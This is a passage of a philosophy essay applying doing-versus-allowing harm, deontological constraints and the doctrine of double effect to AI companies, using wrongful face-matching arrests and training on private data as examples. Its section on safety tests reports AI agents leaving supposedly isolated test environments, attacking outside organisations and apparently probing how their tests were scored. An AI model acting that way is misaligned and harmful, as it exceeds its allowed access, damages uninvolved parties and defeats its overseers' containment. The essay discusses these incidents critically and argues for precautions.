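No firm can ask eight billion people for permission, and a rule that required everyone's consent would let one person block a vaccination programme or a new speed limit. Democracies deal with this by letting people or their representatives vote. A parliament could debate whether the police should use face matching, hear from people the police have wrongly arrested, and set the terms. Indiana's rule against relying on a match and a lineup alone is a small example. Voting gives the people affected a real say, which they don't get when someone merely argues that they would have accepted a policy, and they can change their minds at the next election.

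Voting is different from consent, because people who voted against a law did not agree to it. Any duty they have to accept the result comes from the fairness of the procedure. A procedure is less fair when most voters share a benefit and a minority bears the harm. If nine-tenths of a country's voters look unlike the people the software misidentifies, they can approve it at almost no risk to themselves. Many constitutions protect some rights from majorities for this reason.

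Elections also leave people out. Clearview's database contains the faces of Italians, who have no vote in the American states whose police search it. The risk of extinction is worldwide, so if one country authorises a dangerous gamble to reduce it, most of the people affected have had no part in the choice. A public decision also has a limited scope, as a patient's consent does. A law that lets the police use face matches as leads does not authorise them to jail a man on a match alone, and a legislature's silence about a practice it has never discussed does not amount to approval.

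A legislature that wanted to authorise the example firm's bargain openly would have to vote on the firm's estimate of one in a million, ideally after an independent reviewer had checked it. It could then require the firm to publish its error rates for each group and to pay into a fund for people wrongly arrested. A man jailed by mistake would still have a complaint, but he would know which public decision had exposed him to the risk, and he could campaign to reverse it.

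## Causing harm, allowing harm and preventing a risk one has helped to create

The people the police wrongly arrest never agreed to the example firm's bargain, so the firm has to justify it to them another way. It might say that some people will be harmed whatever it does. If it closed tomorrow, its software would contribute to five fewer wrongful arrests a year, but if its figures are right, 8,000 more people a year would die in expectation because nobody would be doing its research. Its critics would reply that the firm helps to cause the arrests, but would only be failing to prevent the deaths if it closed.

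### Two men and a bathtub

In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels gave the best-known pair of cases contrasting doing harm with allowing it. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but he finds the boy unconscious under the water and doesn't pull him out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews many attempts to define the difference, and nearly all of them face counterexamples.

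Whether a harm would have happened without an agent doesn't determine whether the agent caused it. Frances Howard-Snyder gives the example of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, but Franz has still tortured a man to death. Likewise, a company that causes a harm is not an onlooker, even if a rival would otherwise have caused it.

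Philippa Foot thinks you do harm if you start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop a sequence already under way. Warren Quinn asks whether your most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction, and he sometimes counts what a machine does as your action. Suppose you are on a train heading for someone tied to the track, and you don't brake because you want to reach your destination. Quinn thinks that you kill that person, even though you never moved. A firm is in a similar position if it leaves a harmful automated system running because it wants the income.

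Fiona Woollard develops Foot's idea by asking whether a fact about the agent is part of the harmful sequence or only a condition for it. Smith's push is part of the sequence, while Jones's failure to reach into the water is a condition that lets it continue. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, argues that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

### Taking away a protection

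Someone who removes a barrier to harm is harder to classify. A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter sets up a net below him and leaves for other work. If the man's enemy then pulls the net away and the man dies, the enemy seems to have killed him. But suppose a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. If she disconnects the first patient to save the five, she also removes a barrier to his death, yet she seems only to have stopped saving him.

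Jeff McMahan thinks that a person who removes a barrier merely allows harm if she provided the barrier herself and it either needs more from her or is not yet in operation. This would explain why the doctor, who meets these conditions, differs from the enemy, who doesn't. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put the removal of barriers in a separate category. They think that people must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

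If the example firm ends its research, it withdraws its own help, which it would have to keep providing, so it allows whatever harm follows. But it would do more than allow harm if it switched off the filter that stops its general model from helping with biological weapons. Someone who opens a trapdoor under a man with a noose round his neck removes a barrier between him and death, but she doesn't merely let an existing danger take its course, because nothing threatened him until she opened it. Likewise, help from the unfiltered model would be a new danger that the firm had introduced.

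### Whether the difference carries any weight

Most consequentialists think the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight in itself. Rachels designed his bathtub cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. If most killings are worse than most failures to rescue, it must be for some other reason, such as the killer's motive.

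Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad the act is when it is unjustified. The police need less reason than your neighbour to enter your home without permission, but a police break-in for no good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, Smith and Jones may be equally wicked because neither has any excuse, even though killing needs far more justification than letting die. Quinn's claim is the relevant one for a firm that says its conduct is justified.

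Jonathan Bennett attacked the distinction between doing and allowing harm on different grounds. He argued that you do harm if most of the ways you could have moved would have avoided it, and allow harm if most of them would have led to it. If that is the only difference, it is hard to see why it should matter. But Bennett's test misclassifies some cases. Suppose that unless Henry moves, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still. Most people would say that he lets Bill die, and that he may sit still if that is the only way to save five others.

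The distinction might also depend only on how someone describes a choice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described a treatment as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same result as 400 people certainly dying, only 22 per cent preferred it to the same gamble. The example firm relied on a similar effect when it described its closure as a loss of 8,000 lives. Frances Kamm replies that the distinction holds even when everyone stands to lose something they already have. Suppose you are driving five healthy people to a hospital for anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. You may not run him over, even though the five could lose their lives too.

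Quinn argues that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it because a person has authority over her own body. If others could injure her whenever they stood to gain more than she would lose, her body would not really be hers, and would seem to belong to the community. Howard-Snyder objects that a morality could give priority to any set of rights, even rights over the upper half of the body, and that Quinn hasn't said what is special about rights against harm. Woollard replies that other people's needs can intrude on a person either when others harm her or when morality requires her to put her body and belongings at their service. For those things to be hers, she needs both a constraint against harm and some permission to allow harm.

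A wrongful arrest intrudes on a person in this way. Someone who dies because the firm gave up its research loses only what the firm's help would have given him, and Kamm thinks he has a weaker claim to that. If Collins is right that organisations can't put their own aims first, a company may have less permission than a person to allow harm. That would oblige the firm to do more research, but it wouldn't entitle the firm to get people arrested.

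### Why not commit one violation to prevent five?

People who accept the distinction between causing and allowing harm still face a puzzle about a surgeon whose colleague will kill two patients unless the surgeon kills one. Critics say that a moral theory is inconsistent by its own standards if it forbids the surgeon to kill, a charge that Hogan discusses in *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions* (2010). Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology, and Bruns divides it into two puzzles. One is how it can be rational to avoid a kind of act without trying to make such acts as rare as possible. The other is whether any value that explains this is worth caring about when five people are about to die.

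One answer appeals to Bernard Williams's claim that each of us is "specially responsible for what he does", more than for what others do. On this view, each person must make sure that they don't kill, so you can't comply by killing someone to stop your colleague from killing. This may solve the puzzle about rationality, but it can make you look more concerned about your own innocence than about the five victims. It also doesn't explain why anyone else should stop you. Tom Dougherty thinks that a bystander who could prevent you from killing the one person ought to do so, even if she knows that more people will die as a result.

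The main alternative appeals to the victim's status. Kamm argues that part of a person's moral importance lies in what others are permitted to do to her, not in what they actually do. If you may not kill one person even to save five, then all six are more *inviolable* than they would be if you were permitted to. A murderer who kills the five ignores their status but does not lower it. On this view, the constraint isn't meant to reduce the number of killings, so it doesn't defeat its own purpose when obeying it results in more of them.

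Bruns gives an example in which this answer helps. A trolley is about to kill five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing a very heavy man off a footbridge. If he doesn't, Robin will stop it by pushing two slightly lighter men. Bruce could not obey the constraint if it required him to ensure that nobody pushed anyone, but he can if it expresses the heavy man's status. That status makes the man unavailable for use, even if Robin will treat two others as though they were available.

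Shelly Kagan objects that people would also be more important, in another way, if others could do more to *save* them. A rule that protects each of the six from sacrifice also limits what anyone may do to rescue them, so defenders have to say why protection from sacrifice matters more. Their best answer is probably Quinn's point about authority over one's own body, which another person's need for rescue does not take away.

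### Can you want other people to obey a constraint?

The philosopher Richard Chappell has a newer argument, which concerns what bystanders should hope for. In *The Cost of Constraints* (2021), he imagines five murderers, each about to kill a different victim. A sixth person, the protagonist, might stop all five by killing somebody himself. There are four outcomes to compare:

- **Five Killings:** the protagonist does nothing, and the five victims die.
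- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** he kills one person, and the five live.
- **Failed Prevention:** he kills one person to save the five, but they die anyway.
- **Six Killings:** he murders someone for no good reason, and the five die too.

A bystander who believes in the constraint and wants the protagonist to obey it must prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. But if the protagonist kills his victim anyway, she should care a great deal whether the other five live. She should also think Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings, since the same number of people die and the protagonist's motive is better.

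Chappell argues that these preferences are inconsistent. Let the gap between Five Killings and Six Killings, which is one murder, count as 1. One Killing to Prevent Five ranks below Five Killings, and Failed Prevention ranks no lower than Six Killings, so the gap between One Killing to Prevent Five and Failed Prevention must be less than 1. But that gap should be much greater than 1, because five lives depend on whether the rescue succeeds.

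Kieran Setiya argues that we should prefer Five Killings because "the damage has been done" once the five can be saved only by wrongly killing someone. Chappell replies that, if so, little would be gained by saving them, which seems appalling to believe about five people who are still alive.

A defender of constraints could instead say that the protagonist must not kill but that everyone else may hope he does. Chappell argues against this view in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021). He has since argued that people who hold it should be glad when others reject constraints, since they hope for the same results as consequentialists. That goes too far as practical advice, because people who ignore constraints often miscalculate, with results that even consequentialists have reason to fear.

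Perhaps the best reply is to deny that the four outcomes belong on one scale. The bystander is judging a choice that the protagonist has yet to make when she wants him to refrain, but she takes it as given that he has killed when she hopes that the five survive. She can hold both attitudes if she thinks that constraints govern choices and do not rank complete histories of the world. But she then can't say which of the four outcomes she would prefer overall, and many people will think that she ought to be able to.

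This dispute affects regulators more directly than companies. A developer deciding whether to copy private messages can obey the constraint whatever outsiders hope it will do. A regulator who wants to stop the developer needs a reason to prevent the infringement even when she believes it would save lives. She may not have such a reason if constraints concern only each agent's own conduct. If constraints instead express the status of the people whose messages would be copied, she does have a reason, but then she has to respond to Chappell's argument.

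### When the killings would all be your own

Suppose that you tied five people to a track and set a trolley rolling towards them, intending to kill them. You now regret it, but you can stop the trolley only by pushing a stranger in front of it. The answer that appeals to the agent's own conduct seems to imply that you should push him, since you would then have killed one person rather than five. Kamm has used a case of this kind against that answer. She thinks it obvious that you may not push the stranger, just as Thomson thinks that a surgeon who poisoned five patients may not cut up a sixth to save them.

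In *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013), Kamm extends the point to an innocent driver whose trolley will kill five people unless he acts. She holds that he may steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. But he may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge into its path, or stop it with a bomb if a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. She adds that someone who started a threat earlier and fails to stop it now may only be letting its victims die now, even though he will count as their killer if they do.

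Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, denies that people may violate a constraint to reduce their own total number of violations. Johnson proposes that constraints are relative to the time as well as to the agent, so your not killing anyone now takes priority over the results of what you did earlier. Ingmar Persson doubts that this kind of view can explain why the present should matter so much. Explaining constraints by the victim's status avoids this difficulty, because a stranger's claim not to be pushed in front of a trolley to save five people is the same whoever tied the five to the track.

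Your guilt makes some difference, as Jason Hanna's cases show. Suppose that this morning you poisoned a teapot from which one person will drink this afternoon. You can either warn him or save five other people from drowning. Normally you should save the larger number, but here it seems that you must warn your own victim. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea you poisoned, and you can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. You may not drive over her. You therefore have a stronger duty to rescue your own victims than to rescue strangers, but you have no right to kill someone else to do it.

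These verdicts are easier to accept than to explain. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Hanna's worry about explaining why failing to stop your own earlier act from killing someone is worse than ordinary allowing. Such explanations tend to make the failure as bad as killing now, while explanations of why it is less bad than killing now tend to make it no worse than ordinary allowing. The problem also arises outside poisoning cases. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, compares such cases to climate change, in which past emissions continue to do harm. Unruh would treat them as unusual cases of allowing harm and add a separate argument for why it matters that the harm results from one's own actions.

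### A dilemma for developers

Suppose that a developer infringes people's rights today, adds to the risk of catastrophe by building more powerful models, and justifies the infringements by saying that it is reducing that risk. The cases above suggest an argument against it, though it is not an established result and needs testing. The argument divides the risk according to whose work produces it:

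1. So far as the risk comes from what the developer itself is doing, it can stop. It infringes nobody's rights by not training or not releasing its next model, so it has no need to infringe anyone's rights to prevent that risk.
2. So far as the risk comes from other people, reducing it is a form of aid. The surgeon may not cut up the young man to provide aid, and aid does not ordinarily justify infringing other people's rights either.

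For example, a developer that says it must copy private messages to make its next model safe could instead choose not to build that model. If it wants the messages to protect people from a rival's model, it is like a rescuer who wants to use someone else's property.

The developer might object that stopping would also harm people, because its employees would lose their jobs and its customers would lose a useful product. But nobody has a right to have it keep training new models, and when it withdraws its own help from people who rely on it, it usually allows harm rather than doing it. Some of these people may have contracts, which the developer can fulfill while it stops developing new models.

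Saying that rivals would build the same model would not help the developer either, because its contribution would still be its own, as Franz's case shows.

Thomson's later work supports asking the developer to make the sacrifice itself. In 2008 she changed her mind about the bystander at the switch and concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto a stranger. She imagined that he could also turn it onto himself. If he isn't willing to do that, she argued, he may not sacrifice the stranger to save the five, much as he may not steal a wallet to give to charity. Fitzpatrick replied that no one is morally required to make so extreme a sacrifice, and that the reasons for saving the five remain. This reply defends the bystander well but gives weak support to a company that would only have to give up a product.

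The second part of the dilemma has a gap, because aid sometimes justifies infringing a right. In Thomson's example, passers-by may break open a locked box to get medicine for a dying child. People who believe in thresholds may think that preventing a catastrophe could justify a much graver infringement. The developer can still try to show that the right is weak enough or the benefit large enough, but pointing out that it created some of the danger doesn't help it show either.

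### What stopping cannot undo

The first part of the dilemma fails for dangers that the developer has already released. Suppose that three years ago it published a model's parameters online, thousands of people downloaded them, and the developer has since learned that the model can help to make biological weapons. The copies would remain even if the developer closed today. If its only remaining way to catch people who misuse them were a monitor trained on private messages, the developer could not avoid the danger by stopping, and it would still have created that danger.

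The mountain path is the closest comparison. Like the developer, the poisoner couldn't undo what he had done by stopping, and he still may not drive over the unconscious woman. So the developer may not commit a grave wrong against someone who had no part in releasing the model. The developer's case for committing such a wrong is also weaker than the poisoner's, because the poisoner knows that five people are about to drink, while the developer only suspects that somebody will misuse the model.

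Copying messages, however, is much less serious than killing. If the poisoner could reach his victims by driving across a farmer's field, he should do it and pay for the crops. But an innocent person who had heard about the poison could do the same, because the farmer's right is relatively weak and the need is great. That reason is enough to justify the poisoner's action too. Similarly, if the developer may copy the messages, a public agency that had nothing to do with the model apparently may as well.

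Guilt might still decide closer cases. Kamm suggests a minimal change to Foot's view that would allow this. On the changed view, you may kill to avoid *becoming the killer* of others, but not merely to avoid letting people die. She wants to allow a driver who has been thrown off his trolley to redirect it from beside the track, but she still thinks he may not topple anyone in front of it. Copying messages from people whom the model was not threatening doesn't much resemble redirecting a trolley. A general objection to giving guilty parties more licence is that the more danger a developer had created, the more it could take from bystanders, so a reckless company would have greater rights over strangers than a careful one.

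The developer's guilt does give it a duty to bear more of the burden of reducing the risk. Before it touches anyone's private messages, it should spend its own money on alternatives, such as paying volunteers to write or donate messages. It should put fixing this danger ahead of more glamorous research on dangers that others have created. If it does infringe someone's right, it owes that person more than an innocent rescuer would, because it created the emergency.

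### What the firm can claim credit for

The example firm's figure of one in a million compares the firm as it is with the same firm without its research. To learn what difference the firm makes as a whole, we must also subtract any risk that it creates. Suppose that each year's work on its general model raises the probability of extinction by 0.6 in a million. Compared with a world in which the firm did neither, the expected benefit is

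(1 − 0.6)/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 lives = 3,200 lives.

Of the 8,000 people the firm would protect, it would be protecting 4,800 from itself. It could protect them just as well by not developing the model, without anyone having to go to jail. Other developers threaten the remaining 3,200, so protecting them is aid. This aid is valuable, and the firm should provide it if it can do so permissibly.

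An officer decides whether to make each arrest, but the firm's face-matching software supplies the false lead that starts the process. The firm's position is therefore quite different from that of Jones, who lets a child drown in the bath. If the firm refuses reforms that would prevent four of the five arrests, so as to save money for research, it exposes four people a year to jail in order to aid others. Having contributed to the danger that the research is meant to reduce does not excuse this.

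If the model instead adds two in a million to the probability of extinction each year, the firm as a whole raises that probability by one in a million, an expected loss of 8,000 lives. A consequentialist who considered only arrests and extinction would say the firm should close.

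## Whether the present harm is a means or a side effect

Suppose the example firm lowers the risk of extinction overall, even counting the risk that its own model adds. Its critics may still say that it sacrifices five people a year for everyone else, as the surgeon would sacrifice the young man for five patients. The firm could answer that the surgeon's plan fails unless the young man dies, because the surgeon needs his organs. The firm doesn't need anyone to be wrongfully arrested and would prefer that no one were.

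### The doctrine of double effect

The traditional way of making this difference count is the doctrine of double effect. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that you may defend yourself even if the blow kills your attacker, because you intend to save your own life and his death is "beside the intention". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949. You may do something that you expect to have a good effect and a bad one if:

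1. the act itself is good, or at least neutral;
2. you intend the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not what brings about the good one;
4. you have a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bombers. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill nearby civilians. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Most people think the first raid may be permissible and the second is not. Catholic moral theology absolutely forbids intentionally killing the innocent. Secular versions of the doctrine usually require only that a harm have more justification as a means than as a side effect, which fits the view that rights may be violated when enough is at stake.

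Warren Quinn rejects the traditional doctrine's test in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989). He asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves someone in something because her involvement is useful, and whether she is harmed as a result. If so, he calls it direct agency, even if the harm itself is useful to nobody. He objects to the presumption that "the victim is available for one's purposes". He doesn't forbid direct agency, but he thinks it takes more good to justify it. Nelkin and Rickless build a secular doctrine on the same distinction in *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014).

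### Would the plan still work?

We can tell a means from a side effect by asking whether the plan would still work if the harm didn't happen and everything else went ahead. If the civilians are all in deep shelters, the first bomber still destroys the factory, but the second bomber's plan fails. For Quinn's version, we also need to ask whether the plan would work if the victim had no part in it.

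Whether a harm is a means or a side effect doesn't depend on how the agent feels about it. A spy may be heartbroken at killing his girlfriend after she discovers his identity, but her death is still his means of keeping the secret. The first bomber may be pleased that the deaths will also damage enemy morale, but they are still a side effect if he would have flown the same raid without that benefit.

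People often misjudge whether a harm is a means or a side effect because they start from their disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. Many of us want to say he killed the workman intentionally, though we wouldn't say that of a man who turned the trolley to save five people. Yet neither man needs the workman to be there, so the death is a side effect in both cases. Research by Joshua Knobe suggests that we are generally quicker to call a result intentional when we disapprove of it. A critic who is angry about wrongful arrests may therefore feel sure that the vendor "uses" the people arrested before asking what the vendor's plan requires.

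The test also gives an awkward result in a case of Thomson's, where the side track loops back so that the trolley would hit the five from behind if the body of the one did not stop it. Turning the trolley saves the five only because it hits him, so hitting him is a means, but many people still think you may turn it. Frances Kamm doubts that you intend an effect merely because you wouldn't act unless you expected it. Perhaps she is right, or perhaps some harmful means are permissible. Either way, the test can identify what a plan depends on, but that isn't enough to settle whether the plan is permissible.

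### Describing the harm away

An agent can get around the test by describing what he needs very narrowly. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that the second bomber doesn't strictly need the civilians to be dead, because his plan would also succeed if they only seemed dead until the war ended. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths are so close to what he intends that calling them a side effect seems absurd.

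Some defenders of the doctrine still accept a narrow account of intention. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. She says he intends to absorb the blast with his body, not to die, even if absorbing it is almost certain to kill him. This account is less appealing in Shelly Kagan's example, where someone shoves another soldier onto the grenade. The person who shoves him also needs only a body to absorb the blast, but it would be outrageous for him to call the death a side effect. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, examines the charge that such a narrow account makes the doctrine "limitlessly permissive".

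A developer that copies private messages to train a monitor may also claim that the harm is a side effect, because it only needs examples of how people write and has no wish to invade anyone's privacy.

Quinn's version handles both cases better. The man who shoves the soldier uses him, whatever he says about the death, and the developer uses the people who wrote the messages. But it also counts some admirable acts as direct agency. A surgeon who performs a risky operation deliberately involves the patient, and if the patient dies, the operation killed him. The natural defense of the surgeon is that the patient agreed to the operation and that it was his best chance. Critics reply that consent, not the doctrine, then explains why the operation is permissible. That's true, but a single principle doesn't have to explain every permissible harm.

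Moschella could condemn the shove on other grounds, since she also accepts a norm of fairness that forbids arbitrarily putting one person's good ahead of another's. Philosophers have not generally agreed on a solution to the closeness problem. A sensible precaution is to describe the plan in terms the affected person would use, such as "we read your messages to build a product" rather than "we collected language samples", because the first description is harder to explain away.

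### Scanlon's prime minister

T. M. Scanlon has a deeper objection: he thinks an agent's intentions matter for judging the agent but don't explain why these acts are wrong. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a commander who asks the prime minister to approve a raid on a munitions factory. The raid will kill some civilians and will probably also weaken support for the war. It would be bizarre for the prime minister to answer, "That depends on what you would be intending." Thomson similarly imagines a doctor who hates her dying patient. If he needs and wants a painkiller that will also kill him, he shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

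Scanlon calls the appeal of double effect "illusory" in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), but he still has to explain the cases that make the doctrine attractive. Suppose six patients have the same disease, and the sixth is so ill that he would need all the medicine. The doctor may give it to the other five. Now suppose the five need organs instead, and she withholds the medicine from the sixth so that he dies in time to provide them. In both cases one patient dies untreated and five live, but everyone Scanlon asked said the second was impermissible. The obvious explanation is that the doctor intends the patient's death in the second case. Scanlon instead says that the duty to treat someone has an exception when other people need the same medicine, but not when they would benefit from his death.

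FitzPatrick's *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (2003) replies that this kind of objection misunderstands the role of intention, and it distinguishes types of act from particular performances. One way to develop the idea is to ask what could justify the raid. One available justification depends only on destroying the factory, so even a commander who hates the civilians may fly it. If there were no factory, every available justification would depend on killing them. Liao's *Intentions and Moral Permissibility* (2012) argues that the examples Thomson, Kamm and Scanlon use contain confounding factors, and that cleaner examples show that intention can affect permissibility. McMahan's *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) observes that many moral beliefs fairly stable across cultures seem to presuppose that it does. Their stability is some evidence for this view, though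 stable beliefs can be mistaken.

The prime minister also has a practical reason to care about the commander's intentions, because intentions guide what people do when circumstances change. If the civilians flee the night before, a commander whose target is the factory will carry on as planned, but one whose target is the civilians will go after them. Similarly, a vendor that merely expects arrests will welcome a cheap way to prevent them, while one that needs the arrests will look for reasons to turn it down.

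We can leave much of this disagreement open when judging an AI company. Scanlon also asks whether the proposed benefit can justify an exception to the rule, and he thinks a benefit that comes from somebody's death cannot. So the test remains useful even if he is right, provided we apply it to the company's justification and not to its directors' state of mind.

### Arrests and training data

If the officer who received Robert Dillon's name had checked it properly and left him alone, the vendor would still have received its fee, so the arrest did nothing to help the vendor get paid. Nor was the arrest direct agency in Quinn's sense, even though Dillon's photo was in the database on purpose. The police had no use for his photo, since he wasn't the man they were looking for, and the search would have gone better without it. A wrongful arrest that follows a sale is therefore a side effect on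 either version.

A different contract could change that. If the vendor charged for each arrest, part of its income would come from the arrest of innocent people.

Training data is less straightforward. The firm trains its model on the nurse's post about her depression because it wants text, so her words are a means. This is true even though the firm could have done without any single post, because its plan depends on what people like her have written. The second bomber could likewise have spared any single civilian, but his plan still depends on harming civilians.

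If the model later reveals her illness to an employer, this does not help the firm, which would prefer a model that did not disclose it. Under the traditional doctrine, her loss is therefore a side effect of using her post. Under Quinn's version, it seems to be direct agency, because the firm used her post for its own ends and she was harmed through that use. Direct agency, in his words, "requires neither that harm itself be useful" nor that it be especially close to what is useful.

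Quinn's answer seems right for a medical history but too severe for a remark about the weather. One could say that a firm that uses the remark hardly uses the person who wrote it. How much this matters also depends on which account of privacy one accepts. On the control account, copying private messages without permission is itself the infringement, and the copying is plainly a means.

### Outsiders reached by a safety test

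Developers test whether their models can break into computers, partly to learn how dangerous they are before release. In the summer of 2026, some of these tests reached organisations that were not involved in them. OpenAI concluded in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that in July its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part in the attack.

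Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. Malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

None of these tests required a real victim. The developers would have learned what they wanted to learn, and with cleaner results, if every agent had stayed inside the test environment. METR thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, the break-in was a means to completing the agents' task, but it was not part of OpenAI's plan. The damage to outsiders, who had not consented, was a side effect of a test with a safety aim.

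It would be different if a developer gave a model access to real networks to see whom it would attack. The organisations it attacked would then be part of the experiment, and on Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect, the developer would be using them.

The doctrine concerns harms that the agent foresees. If the developers had no idea that their tests could reach outsiders, the question is whether they were careless, and setting up a test wrongly for months suggests that they were. After these disclosures, no developer can claim not to foresee such harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested an unreleased OpenAI model entirely in simulation, with some safeguards off. It found, without exposing a real company to harm, that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain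 attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

### Accidents that someone hopes for

After such an incident, developers tighten their controls and politicians pay attention. It is tempting to conclude that a few accidents are good for us. A puzzle that Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne set out in *AI Safety* gives the thought some rigour. You are watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk, which will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall. You shouldn't hand it over, because a fall now will break a few bones and a fall later may kill her. The same reasoning applies to AI if three things are true:

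- a serious failure is certain to happen;
- the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be;
- safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.

Safety work would then make things worse. According to the paper, we can't count on safety improving faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, while causing damage takes no precision.

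The paper also raises a good objection to its own argument. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000. You clearly should save the village, so minimising the size of the *first* disaster is the wrong goal. The paper accepts this for the terrorist but adds that, in a less certain case, the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. The argument then depends on how the villagers' deaths would change what other people do.

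Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develop that idea in *AI Survival Stories*. They think one way humanity could survive is by banning the development of extremely powerful AI, and that an accident may persuade people to do so. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", working to turn an accident or a near miss into support for a ban.

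In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh applies double effect to a regulator who believes that only an accident will produce a ban. He interprets the safety rules loosely and waits for one. His plan fails if nobody is hurt, so the victims are his means of frightening the public. Had he relaxed the rules to promote economic growth, the same accident would have been a side effect. Merely letting the accident happen doesn't excuse him. He resembles the doctor who withholds medicine so that her patient's organs will become available, and both Scanlon and his opponents condemn her.

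In their published reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. They also deny that it supports allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense, which they apply mainly to people who are ordinarily expected to help and who know they could have prevented the accident. This is a fair defence of a campaigner who drafts a law in advance and publicises the next disaster, since she has harmed nobody. But we expect regulators and developers to prevent accidents, so the defence doesn't extend to them. The original paper suggests that supporters of leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before it, because licensing would prevent more accidents. A legislator who voted on that ground would be in the same position as Vredenburgh's regulator.

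Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, compare deliberate accident leveraging to terrorism and doubt that it would work. Companies will call a small accident a fixable glitch, and a very large one may come too late. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they are strong enough to win, so there may be no warning. People who did nothing to prevent an accident also make poor advocates after it.

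Their own proposal has a similar flaw. They would let AI put people out of work quickly so that angry workers demand a ban, and they write that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion". Here too, the pain is a means to the ban. They argue that automation is normally a permissible way to harm workers, largely because nearly everybody gains from it in the long run. That justification is hard to apply to a plan to speed up automation to provoke people into stopping it.

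### What a side effect still has to satisfy

A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could truthfully say that she intended only to relieve the pain, but she would still have killed her patient without adequate reason. The fourth condition requires the reason to be serious enough, and any plausible version of the doctrine also requires the agent to look for a less harmful way. Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce the harm they do to civilians. The customary law of war likewise requires each side to take constant care to spare civilians, to give effective warning of an attack when circumstances permit, and to move civilians under its control away from military targets where feasible.

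A developer testing a dangerous model can do the equivalent. It can run the test in simulation when a simulation can answer the question, watch for traffic leaving the test environment, keep someone on duty who can stop the test, and tell outsiders promptly if the test reaches them. These precautions take time and money, which the developer has to supply because the test is its own project.

If the example firm refuses the reforms that would prevent four of its five wrongful arrests a year, it fails the requirement of precaution, even before anyone weighs those arrests against the risk of extinction. None of the arrests is a means to its research, but the firm could have prevented four of them and chose not to.

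The firm needs a proportionate reason for the fifth arrest, and people often judge proportionality by subtracting the harm from the benefit. Moschella objects that trolley cases make this look simple by keeping everyone anonymous. If the one person on the side track is your daughter, or the five are escaped murderers, you can no longer decide by the numbers alone. Critics of double effect go further and say that "proportionate" is so vague that we need other principles to settle each case. They have a point, because the doctrine requires a good enough reason for the fifth arrest but doesn't specify how large a benefit would count as one, or whether a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe is the right kind of benefit.

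## Whether a harmful product can be justified by the safety work it pays for

The example firm defends accepting any wrongful arrests by saying that its sales pay for its safety research. Some real developers defend their whole business in much the same way. The defence is more plausible than it may sound, but people often use it to excuse harms that have little to do with funding that research.

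### The argument, step by step

1. Selling AI models brings a company money, advanced models to study, and influence over its industry and over governments.
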